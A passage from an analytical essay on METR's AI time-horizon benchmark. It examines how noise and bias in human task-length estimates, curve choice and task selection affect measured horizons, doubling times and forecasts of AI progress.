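For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is a quarter. A model with a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. In its March note, METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6, at which the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks and 37% on tasks of 30 hours, the longest in the suite.

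For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. For example, each task in a family of four crossword puzzles counts half as much as a task that is the only one in its family.

A predicted success rate of 50% is an average over tasks, many of which the model always passes or always fails. METR's results page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the horizon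 depends heavily on which tasks METR has at each length and whether those lengths are right.

The model has no term for uncertainty about t. METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts from the data and refits the curve. A task recorded as 16 hours long keeps that length in every draw. The interval shows how much the horizon might differ if METR had chosen other tasks. It also reflects some of the noise in the lengths, because a misjudged length makes a task look unusually easy or hard. But if the noise pushes the horizon in one direction, the whole interval moves with it.

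### Noise makes the curve flatter

Suppose a model solves every task with a true length under 4 hours and fails every longer one. If METR knew the true lengths, the model's 50% and 80% time horizons would both be 4 hours.

Now suppose METR has only expert estimates, that these are as scattered as the estimates METR studied (a standard deviation of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale), and that true lengths are spread evenly on that scale. The model fails some tasks estimated at 2 hours because they really take 5 or 6, and passes some estimated at 8 hours because they really take 3. Its success rate now falls gradually as estimated length increases, instead of dropping sharply at 4 hours. The 50% horizon is still 4 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about 1 hour 40 minutes, although the model hasn't changed.

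Noise affects real curves less because their slopes are already shallow. If a model's true slope were 0.8, the same scatter would lower its 80% horizon by about a fifth.

Most of this reduction comes from long tasks recorded as short. If a ten-hour task is recorded as one hour, a model that should be good at one-hour tasks will probably fail it, and this unexpected failure flattens the curve. A ten-minute task recorded as one hour affects the curve much less, because the model passes it, as the curve predicted.

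A flatter curve can also raise the 50% horizon of a very capable model. The suite has few tasks longer than Opus 4.6's horizon, and most of the model's results come from much shorter tasks at which it usually succeeds. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. When a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range, there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it, so the curve pivots around the 50% point and the horizon hardly moves.

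METR showed how strong this effect is by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

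Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization) that unintentionally flattened its curves. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Why the longest recorded lengths are probably too long

Random error also makes the longest recorded task lengths too long on average. If an expert estimates that a task takes 16 hours, it is more likely to be a 6.4-hour task overestimated by a factor of 2.5 than a 40-hour task underestimated by the same factor, because 6-hour tasks are usually far more common than 40-hour tasks.

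An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that the logarithms of the true lengths follow a bell curve centred on 1 hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under this assumption, there are about ten times as many tasks near 6.4 hours as near 40. Assume also that the estimates have METR's standard deviation of 1.05. The best guess at the true length is then:

log(expected true length) = log(centre) + R × (log(recorded length) − log(centre))

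R is the reliability of the estimates, here 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1.05²), or 0.67. With lengths in hours, the logarithm of the centre is 0 and the logarithm of 16 is 2.77. Multiplying 2.77 by 0.67 gives 1.86, the logarithm of 6.4. A task estimated at 16 hours therefore has an expected true length of about 6.4 hours, and about a one in seven chance of taking 16 hours or more.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls extreme values towards the centre. The adjustment is smaller when the recorded length comes from timed baselines, as the table shows under the same assumptions.

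| Recorded length | Expected true length, one estimate | One baseline | Three baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.1 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 12.7 hours |

The size of the adjustment depends on which tasks METR had to choose from, which nobody knows exactly. If the true lengths centred on 4 hours instead of 1, the expected true length of the 16-hour task would be about 10 hours. Either way, the longest recorded lengths are the most exaggerated, and METR estimated most of those instead of measuring them.

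Rating errors mainly inflate time horizons that are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. If a model passes half of the tasks with recorded lengths around 12 hours, METR's method gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, even if those tasks typically take 5 or 6 hours. A one-hour horizon is inflated little or not at all, because recorded lengths near the middle of the range are about as likely to be too short as too long.

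### Capping the longest lengths

METR tried two ways to estimate how much noise had raised its horizons. The simpler one was to lower every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours and refit the curves. METR chose 8 hours because it had good reason to think that several tasks really take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, while older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less.

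A reduction of that size would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of more than 10 hours. METR is somewhat reassured that several horizons stayed above 8 hours, because it means the high figures aren't due to wildly overestimated tasks at the top of the suite. But no task in the capped data is longer than 8 hours, so a horizon above that comes from extending the curve past the longest task. It therefore depends on the curve's slope, which noise also distorts.

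Capping task lengths is a crude correction. It would lower the horizons even if the original lengths were right, and it doesn't correct the estimate for a two-hour task rated at six hours.

### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR's second method is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, it adds more and checks how the horizons change. If extra noise makes a horizon longer, the noise already in the data has probably made it longer too.

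The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide how much noise the data already contain. METR used the scatter it had found among its estimates and baselines, and treated the SWAA tasks as exact.
2. Multiply each length by a random factor that adds the same amount of noise again, and refit the curve.
3. Repeat this 200 times to see how the horizon changes on average and how much it varies.
4. Do the same with other amounts of added noise, and fit a trend line to the results. METR assumed that each additional dose multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
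5. Follow the trend backwards by one dose, from the actual data to imaginary data with no noise.

For Opus 4.6, the results imply that one extra dose raises the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, from 12 hours to nearly 19. One dose in the other direction divides the 12 hours by 1.57, which gives METR's corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes. The extra dose raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

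The corrected figure is very uncertain. When METR added one dose of noise, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 lay between no change and a 150% increase. The last step also assumes that the trend continues where there are no data. For the most capable models, METR estimates a reduction of about 30% in the 50% horizon, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. For the 80% horizon, it suggests an increase of about 20%, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%.

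The result also depends on the first step, because SIMEX overcorrects if METR's standard deviation for estimates includes some of the baseliners' own scatter. Even so, the pattern across models is what one would expect from shrinkage. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons further from the end of the suite, and noise made no substantial difference to their 50% horizons.

### The choice of curve

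METR tried about a dozen alternatives to the logistic curve, which describes how success falls with task length, on Opus 4.6. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR combined some of these alternatives with the noise correction. The uncorrected horizons below are approximate because they are calculated from METR's corrected figures and percentage changes.

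| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
| Success never above 99.5% | 11 hours | 7 h 4 min |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11 hours | 6 h 49 min |
| Same slope for every AI model | 8 hours | 7 h 51 min |

The curves give much more similar answers after the correction. The shared-slope curve barely changes, probably because noise near the end of the suite can't flatten one model's curve when all the other models help set the slope. Changing the curve and correcting for noise partly fix the same problem, so the reductions they produce shouldn't be added together.

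The shared slope also predicts better. METR tested each curve by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting how the model would do on it, and the shared slope had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11 of them. They also let the curve bend, because difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time, but this made almost no difference for the strongest models.

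If the task lengths contain only random errors, about 8 hours is therefore a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12. But METR also discards failed baselines, which lowers its estimates. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Raising the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes by that much would give about 10 to 11 hours, not far below METR's original estimate. This is only a rough check because it multiplies results from two separate analyses, but it shows that correcting only one kind of error could make the estimate worse.

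It also explains why METR's researchers seem to disagree about the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues expect the recorded lengths to be too short because failures were discarded, while according to the March note, most are probably too long because of noise. Both effects are probably real, but discarding failures mainly affects the measured lengths, while noise mainly affects the estimated ones.

### Which tasks happen to be in the suite

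METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis. The suite has few tasks of any given length, and they differ in subject and in how tidy they are. If the tasks around 10 hours happen to suit a model, its estimated horizon will be too long. METR's confidence intervals allow for this and often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

Cotra reports a wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. It extends much further upwards because the suite has few tasks this model can't do. Of 19 tasks with recorded lengths over 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

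In January, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged suite, which partially tested these intervals. Most of the new horizons were inside the old intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but the two suites share many tasks and their recorded lengths, so errors in those lengths could affect both results.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon a great deal. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model may have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always passed one that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and always passed another that Opus 4.5 had passed 25% of the time.

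Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at the kind of optimisation that RE-Bench requires. But METR assigned every RE-Bench task a length of 8 hours, which could also inflate the model's time horizon. If some of the tasks really take 5 hours, passing them shouldn't count as success at 8-hour work.

The table compares these sources of error for recent models.

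| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Random error in task lengths (SIMEX) | About 30% lower, plausibly 0% to 60% | About 20% higher, plausibly 0% to 50% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
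| Counting failed baselines | 28% to 47% higher | Not given separately |

METR points out that most reasonable changes to its analysis keep the horizon inside its confidence interval. That is easy to achieve for Opus 4.6, because the interval's upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. Some combinations of changes still put the horizon just outside the interval. For example, it is 5 hours 9 minutes with only private tasks, a noise correction and a 99.5% ceiling on success.

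Random error in the task lengths adds little to the width of the intervals. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. An error shared by all the lengths would matter much more, and could arise if the baseliners were all unusually fast or slow. If every length were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. This follows almost automatically from how METR defines a horizon.

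### The 16-hour warning

In February 2026, METR reported that even its enlarged suite was "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using.

Opus 4.6's slope helps to explain why the limit is well below the length of the longest task. Two models with a β of 0.6 and horizons of 16 and 32 hours would have predicted success rates of 60% and 70% on 8-hour tasks, and 41% and 51% on 30-hour tasks. The model with the longer horizon would pass only about three more of the suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. A lucky choice of tasks could easily produce a difference that small, and so could a few task lengths that are off by a factor of three.

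The suite also has no tasks that either model would nearly always fail. To measure a 32-hour horizon well, METR would need tasks of perhaps 100 hours or more to show where the success rate falls. Without them, the estimated horizon depends mostly on the slope, which depends partly on failures at much shorter tasks and on errors in those tasks' recorded lengths.

A model has to do well on nearly the whole suite to get a time horizon above the limit, so such a result is good evidence that the model is very capable on tasks of this kind. The warning means only that METR can't reliably say whether the horizon is 16, 30 or 60 hours.

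Cotra doubted in March that METR could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. The 16-hour limit applied to the old suite, not to the one that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. The new suite's longer tasks extend the range in which METR can tell strong models apart, and they add data to the part of the curve where success is falling.

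Adding longer tasks doesn't remove the errors in task lengths, because the new tasks' lengths are also estimates. Shrinkage would now be greatest at the new upper end. If the true lengths centre on 4 hours, with the same spread and estimation error as in the earlier illustration, a task estimated at 100 hours would have an expected true length of about 35 hours. The estimation error could also be larger than METR's figure of 1.05, which comes from much shorter tasks.

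## How rating errors change the measured pace of progress

METR would still measure the pace of progress correctly if its time horizons were wrong by the same factor for every model. If the proportional error grows with task length instead, a simple formula gives how far off the measured pace is.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

Suppose that recorded task lengths relate to true lengths, in hours, as follows:

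recorded length = c × (true length)^g

The number c is the factor by which METR overstates the length of a one-hour task, and g determines whether that factor changes with task length. If g is 1, every task has the same proportional error. If g is above 1, the overstatement grows with task length, and if g is below 1, METR understates long tasks relative to short ones.

Now take a model that succeeds half of the time at tasks with a true length of H. METR would record those tasks as c × H^g, so that is the horizon it would report. If the true horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months

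reported horizon = c × H₀^g × 2^(g × m ÷ D)

The reported horizon doubles whenever g × m ÷ D rises by 1, which takes D ÷ g months. The doubling time therefore doesn't depend on c at all, while g divides it:

measured doubling time = true doubling time ÷ g

An error in c still shifts forecasts, but only by a fixed number of months. If METR overstates all lengths by a factor of 2.3, models need another 1.2 doublings to reach any given horizon, so with a 4-month doubling time they get there about 5 months later than forecast. Even a tenfold error adds only 3.3 doublings. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly tenfold too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But it finds that this changes timelines by no more than about a year,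 which is how long 3.3 doublings take at 3.6 months each.

An error in g is more serious. The table shows how a true doubling time of 7 months would appear at different values of g, assuming METR has the right length for 6-minute tasks.

| g | Extra overstatement for each tenfold increase in true length | True length of a task recorded as 16 hours | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8-fold (an understatement) | 28 hours | 7.8 months |
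| 1 | None | 16 hours | 7 months |
| 1.1 | 1.3-fold | 10 hours | 6.4 months |
| 1.25 | 1.8-fold | 5.8 hours | 5.6 months |
| 1.5 | 3.2-fold | 2.9 hours | 4.7 months |
| 1.75 | 5.6-fold | 1.8 hours | 4 months |

For rating errors alone to make a 7-month doubling time look like 4 months, g would have to be 1.75, and a task recorded as 16 hours would really take less than two. An error that large is hard to believe across METR's suite as a whole. Expert estimates are typically off by a factor of about 3, in either direction, but the average 16-hour task would have to be overstated almost ninefold. METR has also timed people on 15 tasks that took them more than 4 hours, and with a g of 1.75 a task recorded as 4 hours would really take about 50 minutes. Smaller values of g are plausible, though, and a g of 1.1 would make a 4.4-month doubling time look like 4 months.

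This kind of drift, an error that grows with task length, also occurs in other benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified than on their own tasks. They attributed this to the benchmark's time bands, which they said understate the easy bugs more than the hard ones. The few bugs METR timed suggest how strong the effect could be. People averaged 33 minutes on bugs that METR's formula estimated at 3.9 minutes, and 132 minutes on bugs it estimated at 120. A fourfold difference in measured time had become a 31-fold difference in recorded time. This corresponds to a g of about 2.5, which would make a doubling time of 7 months look like less than 3. Six bugs are far too few to establish the value of g, but the direction matches what Kwa and colleagues found.

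In METR's own suite, random error in the estimates for long tasks raises g, while discarding failed baselines for those tasks lowers it. In the earlier illustration with single estimates, tasks recorded as 1 hour and 16 hours had expected true lengths of 1 hour and 6.4 hours, so four recorded doublings represented only 2.7 real ones, a g of 1.5. In the extreme case where everyone who failed a baseline had run out of time, tasks with true lengths of 2 and 16 hours had measured lengths of 1.9 and 5.2 hours, a g of about 0.5. Both illustrations exaggerate the effects, and nobody knows which effect is larger in practice.

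### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it recalculated the trend. The ranges below are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

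| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement between the old and new trend lines since 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from the same three points. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons. The comparison since 2023 is more informative, and the doubling time for that period is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks.

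The same models produced a faster trend because METR had changed the tasks. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. In the original suite, the later GPT-4 version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, a gap of 4.0 doublings. In the new suite, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a gap of 5.9 doublings. GPT-5 came out 21 months after that GPT-4 version, so the measured pace between them went from one doubling every 5.2 months to one every 3.6 months. The overall trend changed less because these two models' estimates moved more than any others.

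METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also switched software for running the models, but attributes only a small share of the change to that. The revision shows that a reasonable change of tasks can alter the measured pace as much as a moderate drift in the ratings would, but it doesn't prove that the old lengths were wrong.

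*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the latest figures, from METR's November 2026 update. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and their horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America and Faisal both say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the pace of recent models but not to the seven months that METR published in 2025. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024, so it does not show a new acceleration, although the two figures come from different suites.

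The new figure also depends more on estimated task lengths. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge more generally in their title that AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Whether the recent acceleration is real

In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, defended the long-run trend. When the team added random noise to the baselines, the results hardly changed. Kwa argues that even errors correlated with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000.

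Suppose METR overstates the length of its longest tasks threefold relative to its shortest. If the longest task is recorded as 10,000 times as long as the shortest, the true ratio is about 3,300, which makes g about 1.14. A measured doubling time of 7 months would then mean a true doubling time of about 8 months, a difference that would noticeably change few forecasts.

Kwa applies the same reasoning to the other end of the scale, arguing that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. This slightly understates the effect, because a factor of six is 2.6 doublings and only about a dozen doublings separate GPT-2 from o3. But METR fits its trend through many models, so one inaccurate point at the start has a limited effect.

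Kwa's note includes an objection from Tom Cunningham, also at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. This is compatible with Kwa's argument, because Cunningham's objection concerns a much shorter stretch of the trend. If measured horizons rise from 10 minutes to 5 hours, they grow by a factor of only 30. The same threefold overstatement at the top would then make g about 1.5, so if the measured doubling time were 4 months, the true one would be almost 6.

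The error could also go the other way. If METR has underestimated its long tasks, progress in 2025 was even faster than it reported.

The noise correction in METR's March note gives some idea of how much random error alone might change the measured pace. It lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Cotra gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and notes that Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. The horizon therefore doubled in about 2 months without the correction, or about 4 months if only Opus 4.6 needs correcting. Opus 4.5 probably needs a smaller correction too, so the doubling time is likely to be between 2 and 4 months. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same correction removes less than one doubling out of more than 14.

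The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks, would be a better check on the acceleration because it doesn't use human task times. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models drove that change, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The index isn't measured in hours, so a doubled slope doesn't necessarily mean that the doubling time halved. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if errors in METR's task lengths had produced an acceleration of about the same size at about the same time.

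Agreement among benchmarks that do use human times is weaker support. METR found similar exponential trends when it applied its method to other domains. But a critic writing on Transformer, an AI news site, points out that many of those benchmarks also rely on times that annotators guessed, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If annotators tend to overestimate how long the longer tasks take across these benchmarks, all the trends will be too steep.

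Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Even with perfect ratings and no change in the underlying rate of improvement, horizons would therefore have grown unusually fast while models were crossing that range.

### The November reanalysis

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published the most direct test so far of how rating errors affect the doubling time. It replaced METR's fixed human time for each task with an uncertain value, to allow for tasks that few people had attempted, attempts that had failed, and tasks whose lengths METR had estimated because nobody succeeded. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the models' horizons and then to the doubling time. The code is public, and AI wrote practically all of it.

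| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat the human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

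A change of less than 10% would keep a doubling time of 3.6 months between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. The formula predicts a change this small when errors mostly affect c. The 2.3-fold shift changes only c, so it can't affect the doubling time. The adjustment for failed attempts could change the trend's slope slightly if it raises some models' horizons more than others'. But even if it raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, it would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole period.

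ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and g would be below 1. If the people who completed the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast, relative to METR's typical baseliner, as those who completed the 6-minute tasks, g would be about 0.88. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then really be 3.5 months. Progress would be faster than METR reports, so this bias can't explain the acceleration.

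The reanalysis is good evidence that noise, small samples and failed attempts don't invalidate the trend. It is weaker evidence against Cunningham's objection, because nobody has measured the true lengths of most long tasks. If METR's researchers consistently overestimate those lengths, recalculating from the same estimates won't reveal the error.

### Comparing models with people instead of a fixed success rate

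*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human data differently and gets a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It argues against holding models to a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. Extrapolating METR's human results to one-month tasks gives a human success rate of only about 3%, so on this view an AI model need not reach 50% to count as human-level.

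The post therefore fits one success curve to the model and another to METR's baseliners, this time including their failures. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross, below which the model succeeds more often than the baseliners. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but beat the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours.

If h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and hₚ and βₚ are the same quantities for people, the curves cross where

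log(crossing length) = (β × log h − βₚ × log hₚ) ÷ (β − βₚ)

The denominator explains the rapid growth. A model's success usually falls more steeply with task length than people's does, so β is larger than βₚ. As the two slopes become similar, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing length increases sharply, even if the model's 50% horizon stays the same. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.7. A model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 1 would beat them on tasks of up to 83 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it would beat them on tasks of up to about 23,000 hours, or more than 11 years of full-time work.

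Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post's author warned against taking the figure seriously and recalculated it assuming that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on METR's longest tasks, which reduced the horizon to 36 minutes.

A measure can't show how fast AI is improving if it falls from 800,000 years to 36 minutes when one assumption about the baseliners changes. That change is reasonable, because METR's pay scheme encouraged some people to abandon hard tasks. The author argues that the date at which models overtake people is more stable, since it moves only from early to late 2026 under the stronger baseline. But that date comes from a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite time, and the author's tests of whether such a curve fits the data better depended heavily on which models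 were included.

The comparison with people is still useful over the range METR has tested. It can show, without extrapolating either curve, that a model beats METR's contractors on two-hour tasks.

### What forecasts take from the trend

Forecasters use METR's results mainly to estimate when AI will be able to do a month or more of human work. The estimate depends on the current horizon, the doubling time, and whether the doubling time will stay constant.

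The table shows how the first two interact. It starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gives the number of months until models reach a horizon of 167 hours, which METR counts as one month of work.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| 7 h 38 min (50%, corrected for noise) | 31 | 18 | 16 |
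| 1 h 10 min (80% success) | 50 | 29 | 26 |

For a given doubling time, the noise correction adds only 2 to 5 months to the projected time to reach the target. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 adds about a year for the 50% horizon and 21 months for the 80% horizon. The error from a wrong doubling time grows with the distance to the target, while the error from a wrong starting level stays the same.

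Cotra's forecasts illustrate the problem. In January 2026, she calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, because the trend might have accelerated, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. She had other good reasons to revise her forecast, including AI agents that had written a browser and a C compiler. But the estimate that prompted the revision was one of the least certain METR had published.

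Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated soon. Davidson tracked AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so errors in METR's task lengths don't affect that part of the argument.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges extrapolations from METR's chart using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap were constant, it would delay forecasts by about a year and a half at a 3.6-month doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A growing gap would mean a longer doubling time for real work, which matters more for long-range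 forecasts than a constant delay. However, Naam's comparison involves horizons inferred from the Epoch index, and the internal tasks are much messier than METR's, so it doesn't show that METR has misjudged its own task lengths.

Of the inputs to a forecast, the shape of the trend depends most on ratings of long tasks. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, partly because an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon. The AI Futures timelines model, a detailed forecast of when AI will automate AI research, has a parameter for how quickly doublings get easier or harder. Kwa warns in METR's January note that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

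The available data can't determine this parameter well. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. Any change since then would show up mainly in the newest models, whose horizons depend on the tasks with the fewest baselines.

A modest drift in those ratings could easily look like the start of explosive growth. Suppose the true doubling time stays at 4 months, and METR's task lengths are accurate up to 8 hours but have a g of 1.25 beyond that. Once horizons pass 8 hours, the measured doubling time drops to 3.2 months. A forecaster who assumed that each further doubling would take 20% less time than the one before would predict an infinite horizon within 16 months, by which time the true horizon would be 128 hours.

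## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even if METR knew the true length of every task, human time could still be a poor guide to which tasks AI models fail. Kwa and colleagues found an example in a task that asks for a fact from a report stored among local files. They made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and leaving the report's name out of the instructions. The messier version took baseliners 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the report more often.

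### How closely success follows human time

Across METR's suite as a whole, human time is strongly linked to models' success. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variance. In METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), each doubling of a task's length typically multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, renaming the files should have cut o1's success to about 21%. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same link to predict human times from models' results.

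Like reliability, the 83% depends on the range of tasks. It is easy to predict that a model will do better at identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names than at an eight-hour research problem.

Kwa and colleagues compared each model's actual success rate on each task with the rate predicted from the task's length in human time. The gaps between actual and predicted rates had a correlation of 0.38 between models, so when one model did worse than expected on a task, the others tended to as well. This suggests that some tasks are harder for AI than their lengths imply, but errors in the recorded lengths would produce the same pattern. For example, a four-hour task recorded as one hour would look surprisingly hard for every model.

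A common explanation for the link is that a longer task has more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human time. At a constant risk, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly than this, and Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

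*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing different tasks can't show that the risk of failure per minute falls during a task. Suppose the risk stays constant within each task but is low for some kinds of task and high for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would then come from the low-risk kinds, and the average success rate would fall more slowly with length than if every task had the same risk, as it does in the data. The kind of task may therefore matter as much as its length.

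### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested one such difference, which they call messiness. They scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 features of real work that benchmarks often lack. For example, a task gets a point if the environment changes while the model works, if the model can use up a limited resource, or if it has no easy way to check its answer. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

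Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Two of the hardest tasks for their length require the model to work out a hidden function when every test of it is costly. Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so human time may predict AI success partly because it reflects messiness.

These scores are also human ratings, and Kwa and colleagues warn of a bias in them. The researchers chose features they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the list might predict less well for much older or newer models.

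AI models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. This is some reassurance that the trend isn't limited to clean tasks, but most real projects are probably messier than anything in the suite.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

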